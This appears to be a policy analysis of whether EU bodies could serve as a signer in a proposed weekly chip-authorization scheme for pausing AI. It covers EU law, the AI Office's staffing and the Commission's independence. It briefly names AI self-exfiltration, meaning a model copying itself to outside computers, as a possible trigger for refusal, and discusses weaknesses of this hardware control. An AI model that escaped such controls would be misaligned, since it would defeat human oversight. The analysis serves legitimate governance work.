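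A chip law could copy this approach. For instance, it might allow a refusal only if two independent evaluations had found a model copying itself to outside computers, and the developer and national authorities had failed to contain it. An agency that applied conditions like these would probably satisfy *Meroni*. If the law only required the agency to look for warning signs of catastrophe, as Buterin proposes, the agency would have to judge how likely a disaster was and how much economic damage to accept to avoid one. That looks much more like the policy-making that *Meroni* reserves for the EU institutions.

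A precise list is easier to defend in court but more likely to miss a danger that nobody foresaw when Parliament and the Council wrote the list. They could add a general clause for unforeseen dangers, but an agency would probably need the Commission's approval to use it.

The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, reports that the Court has confirmed its power to decide, without another institution's approval, not to rescue or restructure a bank. That judgment probably wouldn't give an agency the same freedom to refuse to sign, although a refusal is also a decision not to act. When the Board decides not to act, it leaves one bank to the ordinary rules. An agency that withheld its signature would stop the chips of thousands of owners who had done nothing wrong, so a court would probably treat the refusal as an intervention.

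### Three ways to hold the key

**The Commission signs through the AI Office.** This is the simplest arrangement, because the Commission is an EU institution and *Meroni* would not prevent it from making a political judgment. The law would still have to settle the main choices, including what counts as a reason to refuse. The commissioners normally decide together but can authorize one commissioner to take routine measures, so they could treat the weekly signature as routine and leave any refusal to all 27.

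A refusal could then be challenged under Article 263 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012). Member states, Parliament and the Council can always sue. Companies can challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them directly and individually. The Court has read this requirement strictly since 1963, when it rejected a challenge by Plaumann, a German clementine importer, because anyone could have entered the same trade. A missing signature would affect every chip owner in the same way, so no owner could easily claim to be affected individually.

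Chip owners would have a better chance under another part of Article 263, which allows challenges to a "regulatory act" that concerns them directly and needs no further measures to take effect. A refusal to sign seems to meet that description, since the chips would stop automatically. A cloud company that owned the chips could probably sue, but its customers might fail because the halt would affect them only through the company.

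**A new EU agency signs.** If the agency decided alone, chip owners could sue it under much the same rules, although the law creating it could set special conditions for such cases. If the agency needed the Commission's approval, it could follow the EU's procedure for failing banks. Under that procedure, the Single Resolution Board adopted a plan on 7 June 2017 to deal with Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. Two EU bodies can therefore make a drastic decision together well within a week, at least when both have prepared for it.

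That arrangement changes who must defend a decision in court. In May 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a challenge by Russia's Sberbank to another of the Board's plans (*Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber) of 15 May 2025*, 2025). The Court treated the plan as a preparatory act that nobody could challenge by itself, and found that the Commission's endorsement did not concern Sberbank directly. If judges treated a refusal to sign in the same way, chip owners would have to sue the Commission, even if the agency had done all the technical work.

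**The Council instructs a technical key holder.** Ministers of the member states would decide, and the body with the key would only carry out their decision. The EU already has something similar for Galileo, its satellite navigation system. The *Council Decision on the security of systems and services* (2021) lets the Council of the European Union instruct the agency that runs the EU's space programme when the system, or somebody's use of it, threatens European security. The Council must be unanimous. If there is no time for it to meet, the High Representative can give provisional instructions that last at most four weeks. The procedures may include instructions written in advance, and the participants hold an exercise every year.

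Unlike Galileo, which keeps running unless somebody intervenes, a chip would stop unless somebody signed. If the Council had to approve every signature unanimously, one government could halt the world's chips by voting against. If the key holder signed automatically until the Council unanimously told it to stop, one government could prevent a pause. This second arrangement is closer to Galileo and much less likely to cause an accidental halt. Under the Galileo rules, the High Representative could withhold about four weekly signatures before needing all 27 governments to agree, whereas Buterin's pause would last at least 52 weeks.

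The Galileo decision belongs to foreign and security policy, where every government keeps a veto, so this design is the most promising for military chips. It is also the hardest to challenge, because the Court has no jurisdiction over most decisions in this field under Article 24 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*. A company whose data centre had been shut down might therefore have no European court to turn to.

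The Court can still review whether the Council is using foreign policy to take over powers that belong elsewhere, which Article 40 forbids. Opponents would argue that a civilian data centre in Frankfurt is an internal-market matter. A foreign-policy decision also cannot be a legislative act, so the EU would still need an ordinary law to make manufacturers install the authorization check.

### A court and a weekly deadline

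Under the first two designs, a court could order interim relief within days, but a full judgment would come long after a soft pause had ended. In the Banco Popular case, the General Court, which hears most such actions first, dismissed the main challenges on 1 June 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgments of the General Court in Cases T-481/17*, 2022), almost five years after the decision they contested. The Court of Justice ruled on one of the appeals in October 2024, more than seven years after that decision.

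Interim relief would also work differently. When a judge suspends a ban under Article 278, printed in *Institutional and Financial Provisions*, the banned activity can resume. Suspending a refusal to sign would not produce a signature, so the judge would have to use a separate power, under Article 279, to order the EU to sign. Even then, the chips would stay off if another signer refused. If only the EU had refused, a single judge would in effect decide whether the world's AI was safe enough to restart, perhaps after reading the evidence for a day or two.

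A refusal would also have to be proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would have worked and the harm it causes is not excessive. This is hard to show with a device-independent signature, because the signer cannot start by refusing only one laboratory. If the Commission knew which model was dangerous, judges would ask why it had not first used its AI Act powers to withdraw that model. The Commission would have a better answer if it did not know the source of the danger, or if the danger came from a laboratory outside its reach. The short interval would also help, because each refusal would last only a week before the signer had to reconsider it, while ESMA could leave its restrictions in place for up to three months between reviews.

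The people affected by a refusal might not get a hearing first. EU law gives a person the right to comment before an authority takes an *individual* measure against them, but a refusal that stopped everyone's chips would probably count as a general measure. Even if the right applied, an emergency could justify limiting it. The right to be heard was also an issue in one of the Banco Popular cases, *Case T-523/17* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), and the General Court dismissed that action too. The case also concerned the EU's liability for damages, and a worldwide halt would invite much larger claims.

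The EU could do some of this work beforehand by consulting chip owners when it writes the criteria for refusal. It could then publish its reasons with each refusal and hear objections before the next signature is due. Seven days would be enough for written comments from the largest data centre operators, but hardly enough to hear thousands of owners or test disputed evidence about a model. The law would also have to specify what happens if a hearing runs past the deadline.

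## Does the AI Office have the people and knowledge to judge when to refuse?

To decide each week whether to sign, the AI Office would need current information on what the most capable models can do, what has recently gone wrong with them, and who is using very large amounts of computing power. Its staff would have at most seven days to judge whether the evidence pointed to a danger serious enough to justify stopping every governed chip, and to write down reasons that could withstand a court challenge. The Office has some of this information, but probably too few people and too little independent information to make that judgment well.

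On 16 November 2026 the Office briefed the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the AI Act from commercial and non-commercial perspectives. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the discussion reviewed AI capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research. Automated research matters to a signer because it could shorten the time between the first warning sign and a catastrophe. People in the Office therefore already follow much of what a signer would need to, though briefing a forum is very different from deciding each week whether to sign.

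The biggest gap in the Office's knowledge is how computing power is being used. The AI Act covers the total computing power used to train a model, but it does not require data centres to report what they are running now. The Office would mostly depend on a company, a whistleblower or a government to tell it about a huge unexplained training run.

### Counting the staff

The AI Office employs more than 140 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament this in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Eunews (2024) had reported a planned staff of 140 in May 2024, so the Office took about two years to reach its intended size. A Commission web page still listed "more than 125" in May 2026, but that number was probably out of date, since Transformer's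 *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had already reported it in autumn 2025.

Only two of the six units listed in data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* would help decide whether to sign an authorization. They are the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit, which looks at how risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, are managed. The other units cover areas such as robotics, health and AI for societal good. The two relevant units made up about half of the Office's staff, with 71 people around 1 August 2026 according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

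Counts of the safety unit alone, where the specialists in frontier risk work, differ slightly but are all around 40. In June, Virkkunen said it had "over 40" people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit, apparently the same one, at 36. The newest figure, about 40, comes from a New York Times article of 27 September, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Some people may have left over the summer, or the sources may count temporary staff and unfilled posts differently.

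Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis describes about 40 extra posts that should become available in the two units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case many of the new staff will not start until 2027. If nobody left, the two units would then have about 110 people. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported an earlier plan for 53 new staff, but it also covered a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under supervision.

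The Office sent questions to more than 30 providers in August, so the two units have roughly two people for each provider. The same people also write guidance, deal with complaints and prepare the possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Weekly signing would add to that work. Keeping a single desk staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time people once holidays and illness are included. Keeping three specialists on duty at all times, say for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, would take about 15 people, more than a third of the safety unit. Having specialists on call at night would take fewer people, but the Office would still need enough of them to cover for one another.

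### Pay, passports and the British comparison

The Office has struggled to hire. Transformer found that it advertised lightly taxed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. As Commission staff, the Office's employees must be EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Applications take several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. European specialists often prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

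Senior posts have taken even longer to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but in autumn 2025 the Office still had neither an adviser nor a head of its safety unit. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, as adviser.

Even so, the safety unit has attracted some strong researchers. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organization RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to that institute in 2025.

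The institute, the obvious comparison for the AI Office, had about 250 people in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It began with £100 million (about $135 million), roughly two and a half times the AI Office's €46.5 million (about $55 million), according to figures that Transformer takes from the Center for Future Generations. Starting budgets are only a rough guide to what either body can spend today.

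The gap has narrowed by another measure, the ratio of British to EU staff. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss 2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, compared more than 150 people at the British institute with about 30 working on the Act at the AI Office, a ratio of about five to one. The institute's 250 people are about three and a half times the 71 in the Office's two enforcement units, although the British figure is a year older and has probably changed.

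The British institute has no comparable law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on the models, while many of the Office's 71 people do legal and administrative work. But the Office can demand a model's weights and fine a company that refuses, which could let a smaller team learn more if it had the skills to use the weights.

### Borrowing expertise

The AI Office's widest source of outside knowledge is the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that first met in summer 2026. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Panel can send the Office a qualified alert, a formal warning with reasons, when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for being treated as a systemic risk. The Office can then demand information or test the model.

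The Panel's 60 experts can cover many subjects that a unit of 40 cannot. They could probably write an alert within days if the evidence were already public. But the Panel cannot make a company hand over documents. It has to ask the Commission to request them, and the Commission must then wait for the company to reply. An alert about a particular model would also be of limited use if the first sign of danger were, for example, a wave of attacks by an unknown AI system.

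Abate could respond much faster, since a scientific adviser can read the evidence and give an opinion the same day. No single adviser can be an expert in both computer security and virology, so the adviser would be most useful for weighing specialists' conflicting reports and turning them into a recommendation.

Outside evaluators could do the practical testing. The Commission may appoint them from the Panel or elsewhere, but Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the Office's own team. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the Office also planned to hire contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models, through a six-lot tender worth €9.08 million.

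Once the Commission has checked an evaluator's ties to providers, the evaluator still needs access to the model and a suitable test. An evaluator starting from nothing would be unlikely to produce a reliable answer within a week. A contractor who had already passed the checks and tested an earlier version of the model could be useful in that time. One the Commission hired during the emergency would be more likely to help with the later decision to restart the chips.

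Other public bodies can help too. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The EU also belongs to an international network with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI. If the British institute found a dangerous capability, it could tell the Office within minutes. The Office would still need to know whether it could repeat the result, and whether the institute's agreement with the developer allowed the institute to share the evidence.

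### How much more would be enough?

Pour Demain, a policy organization that campaigns for stronger AI oversight, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that it made this recommendation after finding the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but does not give the calculation, so the number is hard to check. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), on a Czech technology site, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter.

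If the posts expected in 2027 are all filled, the two enforcement units will need about 50 more people by 2030 to reach 160. That seems achievable. But Pour Demain's estimate is for enforcing the AI Act, and nobody has yet estimated how many more people the AI Office would need to decide each week whether to authorize the world's chips.

Voss wanted more staff sooner, and in December 2024 he called for over 200 people in the same two units by the end of 2025. Seven months after that deadline, the units had about a third of that number. In autumn 2026, after the summer's AI hacking incidents, Voss also criticized how the Commission works. He said in a Politico podcast, which Uuk summarizes, that its methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss is a political ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and belongs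 to the same party, so his criticism is not routine opposition. Hiring alone would not solve this problem, since 200 people could still be too slow if every important decision had to pass through many layers of approval.

In November 2026, the AI policy and safety organizations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the open letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow up its questions to companies with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers say about their computing power and evaluation results.

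For some decisions, the AI Office's ability to check a laboratory's claims matters more than the size of its staff. A laboratory might report that its new model could not complete any test of dangerous hacking skills. If the laboratory had tested the model badly or left out the most worrying result, even a large team could read the whole report and wrongly sign the authorization. To find the problem, the Office would have to run the tests itself or send someone it trusted to run them.

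The tests also depend partly on companies' choices. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Two laboratories may both report that a model is safe after using very different standards. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without forcing every company to make the same ones. This would help the Office compare companies, but not decide how cautious to be.

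Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The Office could also learn more this way, because the teams might hear about an escape or a sudden jump in ability on the day it happened. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. Whether the blog post or OpenAI's formal notification came first, the EU depended on the company for the news. But Hungary's proposal would require many specialists. Placing two at each of ten laboratories would take 20, or about half of the current safety unit.

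In a joint statement published on 16 November 2026, the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics advisory group also argue that Europe must become better able to evaluate and govern AI systems "independently of the companies and non-European actors ...". The statement, available as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calls for more scientific and technical expertise, better evaluation infrastructure and fewer strategic dependencies.

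This makes borrowed expertise a less complete answer to the critics. Help from the Scientific Panel or ENISA fits the advisers' recommendation well, although ENISA would depend on any developer that could withdraw its access. The British institute is a better source of independent evidence than a laboratory's safety team because it doesn't develop the models, but the EU would have no right to its help, even when it needed that help most.

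The AI Office is better staffed than it was two years ago. The number of people working on enforcement has more than doubled since Voss counted about 30, and the extra posts should bring another large increase. At that rate, the Office may well become a capable regulator of AI models. But a regulator can take several months to investigate a company, and can correct a misunderstanding when the company replies. The Office would have less time to correct a mistake as a signer of chip authorizations, because a wrong refusal would stop the world's governed chips within days.

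### Would it be enough to sign by default?

Defenders of the Office could reply that a small staff would be enough if the Office signed by default each week, without having to prove that AI is safe, and refused only when it saw strong evidence of an approaching catastrophe. In most weeks there would be no such evidence, so the decision would be easy.

This makes some sense under Buterin's three-out-of-three rule, because the other signers can correct a mistaken signature by refusing to sign, but cannot correct a mistaken refusal. A signer that knows very little therefore does the least damage by signing. But such a signer also adds very little protection. If the Office would miss nine out of ten real emergencies, its key could help in only one of the ten. The scheme might even become less safe if the other signers checked less carefully because they believed the Office was checking.

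Even with a default in favour of signing, the Office would need to raise very few false alarms. Suppose that one week in ten years, or 520 weeks, is dangerous, and that the Office has an 80% chance of recognizing it. Suppose the Office also misreads the evidence and refuses in 1% of ordinary weeks. Over ten years, it would on average refuse wrongly about 519 × 0.01 ≈ 5.2 times and rightly 0.8 times. Only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 5.2), or about 13%, of its refusals would be justified.

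Half of the refusals would be justified only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.15%, or one mistake in roughly 650 ordinary weeks. The figures are invented, but the same difficulty arises with any rare danger. If the Office demanded stronger evidence before refusing, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real emergencies. Reducing both kinds of error requires better information and people who can interpret it.

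The default also helps little once a pause has begun. Buterin's soft pause would last one to two years, so the Office would have to refuse 52 to 104 times in a row. If it resumed signing after the first week without fresh evidence of danger, the pause would end almost immediately. If it continued to refuse by default, it would need to know when the danger had passed. Its staff might have to establish that a laboratory had secured every copy of a model, or that a new safeguard worked, which could be harder than recognizing the original danger. The evaluators would also need computing power for their tests, but their chips would have stopped too unless they had kept some outside the scheme.

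A small Office could more plausibly act on warnings from others. It might sign every week unless the Scientific Panel issued an alert and two independent evaluation bodies confirmed the danger. Its staff would have to check that a warning was genuine, but that is easier than discovering the danger themselves, and they could rehearse the procedure beforehand. A safety unit of 40 people might manage that, and a larger one probably could. But the Panel and the evaluators would need access to the most dangerous models before their release, which the Office cannot yet guarantee.

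## How independent is the AI Office of governments, industry and its own Commission?

The AI Office has strong legal protection against instructions from member states but almost none against instructions from the commissioners it works for. The Commission, which the Office is part of, has a mixed record of resisting pressure from companies and the United States.

Most of this pressure would push the EU to keep signing, since a halt would be expensive for governments and companies. But some of it might push the EU to refuse, because Europe has far fewer large AI data centres than the United States, so a worldwide pause would cost European companies less than their American competitors. The US government would probably suspect a commercial motive behind any European refusal, even if there was none.

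### Who can give the Office orders

The Office has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. It belongs to a Commission department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Its head reports to the department's director-general, who works under Virkkunen, so the commissioners could overrule the Office's experts on whether to sign any authorization.

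Commissioners are better protected. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government and oblige member states not to try to influence them. But each government proposes its country's commissioner, so a commissioner who hopes for a second term has a reason to stay on good terms with that government. The Commission's president also has a say in the choice. In September 2024 Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who had overseen the AI Act, resigned and accused the president, Ursula von der Leyen, of asking France to withdraw his nomination in return for a more influential post.

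Member states also follow the Office's work through the AI Board, where each of the 27 has one representative. The Board advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities, but it cannot give the Office orders. The Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote and provides its secretariat. Until now the country holding the Council's rotating presidency has been able to chair the Board, as Ireland did on 18 November 2026. Uuk reports that at that meeting the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term.

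Governments have much more influence when they make law together in the Council. A March 2026 working paper on the European Parliament and Council's Digital Omnibus collects drafting suggestions from 21 of the 27 member states. A government that disliked how the EU used its key could therefore try to change the law governing later signatures, though it could do little about the next one.

### The standard for data protection

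EU law requires far more independence of data protection authorities than of the AI Office. In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), decided in 2010, the Court of Justice ruled against Germany because its regional governments supervised the offices that policed companies' use of personal data. The risk of political influence was enough, and the Commission did not have to show that any government had interfered. The Court reasoned that officials who know what their supervisors want may comply before anyone asks them to.

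A 2012 judgment against Austria (C-614/10) concerned a body even more like the AI Office. The Austrian data protection authority was formally free from instructions, but its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, its managing member was a federal official under a superior's supervision, and the chancellor had a right to be informed about all its work. The Court held that the authority therefore lacked complete independence. The AI Office would clearly fail the same test, since it is part of a department and its superiors may give it instructions.

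The European Central Bank has even stronger protection, because the EU treaties bar EU institutions and governments from instructing it, and changing the treaties requires every member state's agreement.

Courts are unlikely to apply either standard to the AI Office under current law. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, but it places the Office inside the Commission and relies on the Commission's independence. This arrangement is normal for a product regulator, but if the Office signed chip authorizations, the same political body would both set the EU's AI policy and decide whether AI may continue to run.

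### How the high-risk rules came to be postponed

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover uses of AI such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding on loans and keeping critical infrastructure safe, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the summer of 2025 dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause. On 4 July Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, told reporters there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause.

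Four and a half months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in the Reuters article *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback*, list cutting red tape, heading off criticism from large technology companies and making Europe more competitive among the Commission's aims. The United States had also pressed for changes, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application*. The Commission insisted that the adjustments were minor and not a step backwards, but Agence Europe judged that it had had little success in persuading people.

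The Commission's main argument for delaying the rules for high-risk AI was that the harmonized standards were late. Companies normally show that they comply with an EU product law by following these detailed technical specifications. Without a delay, they would have had to obey the rules before anyone had worked out how to test for compliance. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* notes intense lobbying for a delay, but also explains that the Commission tied the new date to the availability of standards and other support.

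That argument has some force, but companies can also influence the standards. Private standards organizations write them, and industry experts do much of the work. In a letter to the Commission on 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked to discuss whether it had legal means to make these organizations more open (Anjinho, 2026). By November she was asking the Commission to ensure more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a chip law relied on similar standards to define a dangerous model, companies could influence the signer's decisions long before any emergency.

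Elected politicians then took over the proposal. Parliament preferred fixed dates to a deadline that depended on the standards, and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Its talks with the governments collapsed at one point over machinery and medical devices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, but the two sides agreed in May. Most rules for high-risk AI will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026).

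This history shows that the Commission can abandon a firm public position within months when industry, the United States and several governments want the same thing. In an emergency, all three might want the chips to keep running. The history does not prove that the Commission gave in to lobbying, because the standards were late and a large majority in Parliament wanted a delay.

As Christoph points out, the delay did not affect the rules on general-purpose models. The same law also gave the AI Office more to supervise. So the Commission relaxed its timetable for ordinary uses of AI but kept, and in places extended, its control over the most capable models.

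### Promoting AI and policing it

The Commission also wants Europe to build and use much more AI. Its web page on the law, *AI Act*, groups the Act with the AI Continent Action Plan, the AI Innovation Package and the AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to publicly funded supercomputers. In April 2026 Virkkunen presented the Digital Omnibus and a competition to develop European AI models as parts of one approach that manages risk while encouraging innovation, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026).

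The conflict is unusually direct for chips, because the Commission plans "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and wants to help pay for them. Refusing to sign would switch off chips that the Commission had spent years persuading governments and investors to buy. Virkkunen, who is responsible for both enforcing the AI Act and expanding Europe's computing power, would have to help decide whether the danger justified switching them off.

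Other countries have separated promotion from regulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a new agency. Critics had complained for years that it put promotion first.

Keeping the two together has some advantages. An institution that helps to build data centres knows who runs them and what depends on them, and it has a reason to consider the harm from an unnecessary halt. A body responsible only for preventing catastrophe might refuse to sign too readily, because the public would blame it for a disaster but not for discoveries that a pause had delayed. Still, a signer has to be willing to refuse, and the Commission's industrial plans give it an ongoing reason to keep signing.

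### The envoy for industrial AI

On 3 June 2026, less than four weeks after the deal on the postponement, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as its Special Envoy for Industrial AI. He advises von der Leyen and Virkkunen, and his mandate covers data centres, the semiconductor supply chain and the use of AI in industry, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027. A commissioner deciding whether to sign a chip authorization during his term would therefore be advised on chips by the chairman of one of Europe's largest industrial companies.

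Siemens had a direct interest in the AI Act. According to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*, the company had helped weaken the Act only weeks earlier. The Good Lobby, a campaign group that opposes the appointment, reports in *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* that Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.

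Forty-one members of the European Parliament, led by Benifei, asked the Commission to publish Snabe's declaration of interests and its full assessment of possible conflicts. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission did not regard Snabe's Siemens chairmanship as a conflict. Regnier said the Commission stood fully behind the AI Act and that the adviser was "there for the other side", meaning innovation.

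The Commission says it assessed Snabe's outside activities thoroughly before the appointment. He agreed to suspend his seats on Google Cloud's advisory board and the board of C3.ai, an AI software company. The Commission also announced safeguards for the period after he leaves, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). In August it told members of Parliament that it could not release documents from the assessment because of privacy concerns, according to Borak's *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (2026). The members therefore could not check whether the assessment had been thorough.

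Four campaign groups had asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. In their letter of 10 June, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), they argue that no safeguard could remove the conflict and cite the Commission's own rules on special advisers. According to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (2026), the groups also object to Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power generation for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. A worldwide halt of AI chips could hurt both companies.

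Three months later the groups still had no answer. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) explains that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September, but only into the missing reply. On 12 November she published case 73718, which concerns the appointment itself. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) lists two issues: the handling of conflicts of interest and a lack of openness in decision-making.

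The Ombudsman cannot cancel an appointment, and she may not decide case 73718 in time to influence Snabe's. One of her inquiries, into a report by the social media company X, took more than 19 months. If this case takes as long, Snabe's mandate will end more than a year before the decision.

Bertuzzi recalls that in 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber. The European Ombudsman (2016) opened a wider inquiry into special advisers the following year, but it ended without a finding of maladministration, and the Commission accepted suggestions for improvement.

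Snabe does not work for the AI Office and has no vote on enforcement, so the affair is poor evidence that industry controls the Office's cases. It is more relevant to the commissioners above the Office, who would make the final decision on a refusal. They chose an adviser with large outside interests, judged those interests acceptable and kept their reasoning private. A foreign government asked to trust the EU with a key would want to see that kind of reasoning.

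### What happened when the Commission fined X

The dispute with Elon Musk's company X is a better test of how well the Commission resists foreign pressure. In December 2023, the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X. On 5 December 2025, it fined the company €120 million for misleading users with its paid "verified" badges, keeping a poor public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. It left the more political part of the case, about illegal content and disinformation, for later.

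Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the fine an attack on all American technology platforms and on the American people. Within the month, the US trade representative had threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and the State Department had barred Breton and four other Europeans from the country, accusing them of promoting censorship. Breton had left the Commission more than a year earlier, so the ban showed officials that the United States might punish them personally even after they left office.

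The Commission did not withdraw the fine. In January 2026 it opened another investigation into X, this time over sexualized images made by Grok, the company's AI chatbot. The cases it is now preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest that the threats have not stopped it from pursuing American companies.

Outside pressure may have had more effect on timing. In September 2025, during tense trade talks with the United States, the Commission postponed a planned €2.95 billion fine on Google after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected. It announced the fine four days later. A four-day delay hardly matters in an antitrust case that has lasted for years, but it is more than half the time available for a weekly signature. If a signer wanted to postpone a refusal past the deadline, it would have to either sign or let the chips stop before it was ready.

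The X case shows that the Commission can withstand moderate pressure, but nobody knows how it would behave under pressure many times greater. The Commission fined one company €120 million, and the United States responded with threats and five visa bans. Refusing to sign chip authorizations would halt nearly every large American AI data centre, including those the US government uses, and Washington could respond by imposing tariffs, cutting off cloud services or reducing its military support for Europe.

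The Commission also refused even to examine whether it could publish a report in which X assessed its own risks. The European Ombudsman found this to be maladministration in *Commission should analyse risk assessment report of social media firm X* (2025). According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*, the Commission argued that it could presume such reports to be confidential and did not follow her recommendation. A signer would hold similar reports on dangerous models and have good reasons to keep some of them secret. But if other countries saw none of the evidence, they could hardly tell an honest signature from one given under pressure.

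### Is the Commission a non-military body?

Buterin wants at least one of the three signers to have no military affiliation, but does not define the phrase. The Commission meets this condition if the phrase means being part of the armed forces or taking orders from them. It commands no troops, the EU treaties forbid using the EU budget for military operations, and the AI Office does not supervise military AI.

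However, the Commission is putting more and more money into weapons. It runs the European Defence Fund, which has about €7 billion for military research and development between 2021 and 2027. It also runs a programme that offers governments up to €150 billion in loans to buy arms. Since December 2024 it has had a commissioner for defence and space, Andrius Kubilius. In July 2025 it proposed €131 billion for defence and space in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, about five times as much as before.

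But a body that pays for military AI may want the same exemptions as the armed forces, even if it has no soldiers. Since the commissioners usually decide together, Kubilius would have a say in any refusal that stopped defence contractors' chips during a rearmament programme. That would make the Commission a poor candidate for the seat that has to be non-military, and a worse one as its defence budget grows.

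It could still hold one of the other two keys. If the Council and the High Representative controlled the EU's key, as they do for security decisions about Galileo, the EU would be even less suited to the non-military seat. The High Representative also heads the European Defence Agency and oversees the EU's military staff.

### Should elected politicians decide?

Many people would see political control as a strength. A soft pause could interrupt medical research, close businesses and put people out of work across the world. Unelected specialists would have little right to impose one alone, and if they were wrong, the public should be able to remove whoever was responsible.

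The European Parliament can hold the Commission accountable to some extent. It elects the Commission's president, approves the commissioners as a group and can dismiss them all by a two-thirds vote. A motion to dismiss von der Leyen's Commission failed in July 2025, with 175 members in favour and 360 against. Parliament cannot dismiss only the commissioner who made a bad decision about chips, so the threat is rather blunt. It also protects only EU citizens, although a device-independent signature would affect people everywhere.

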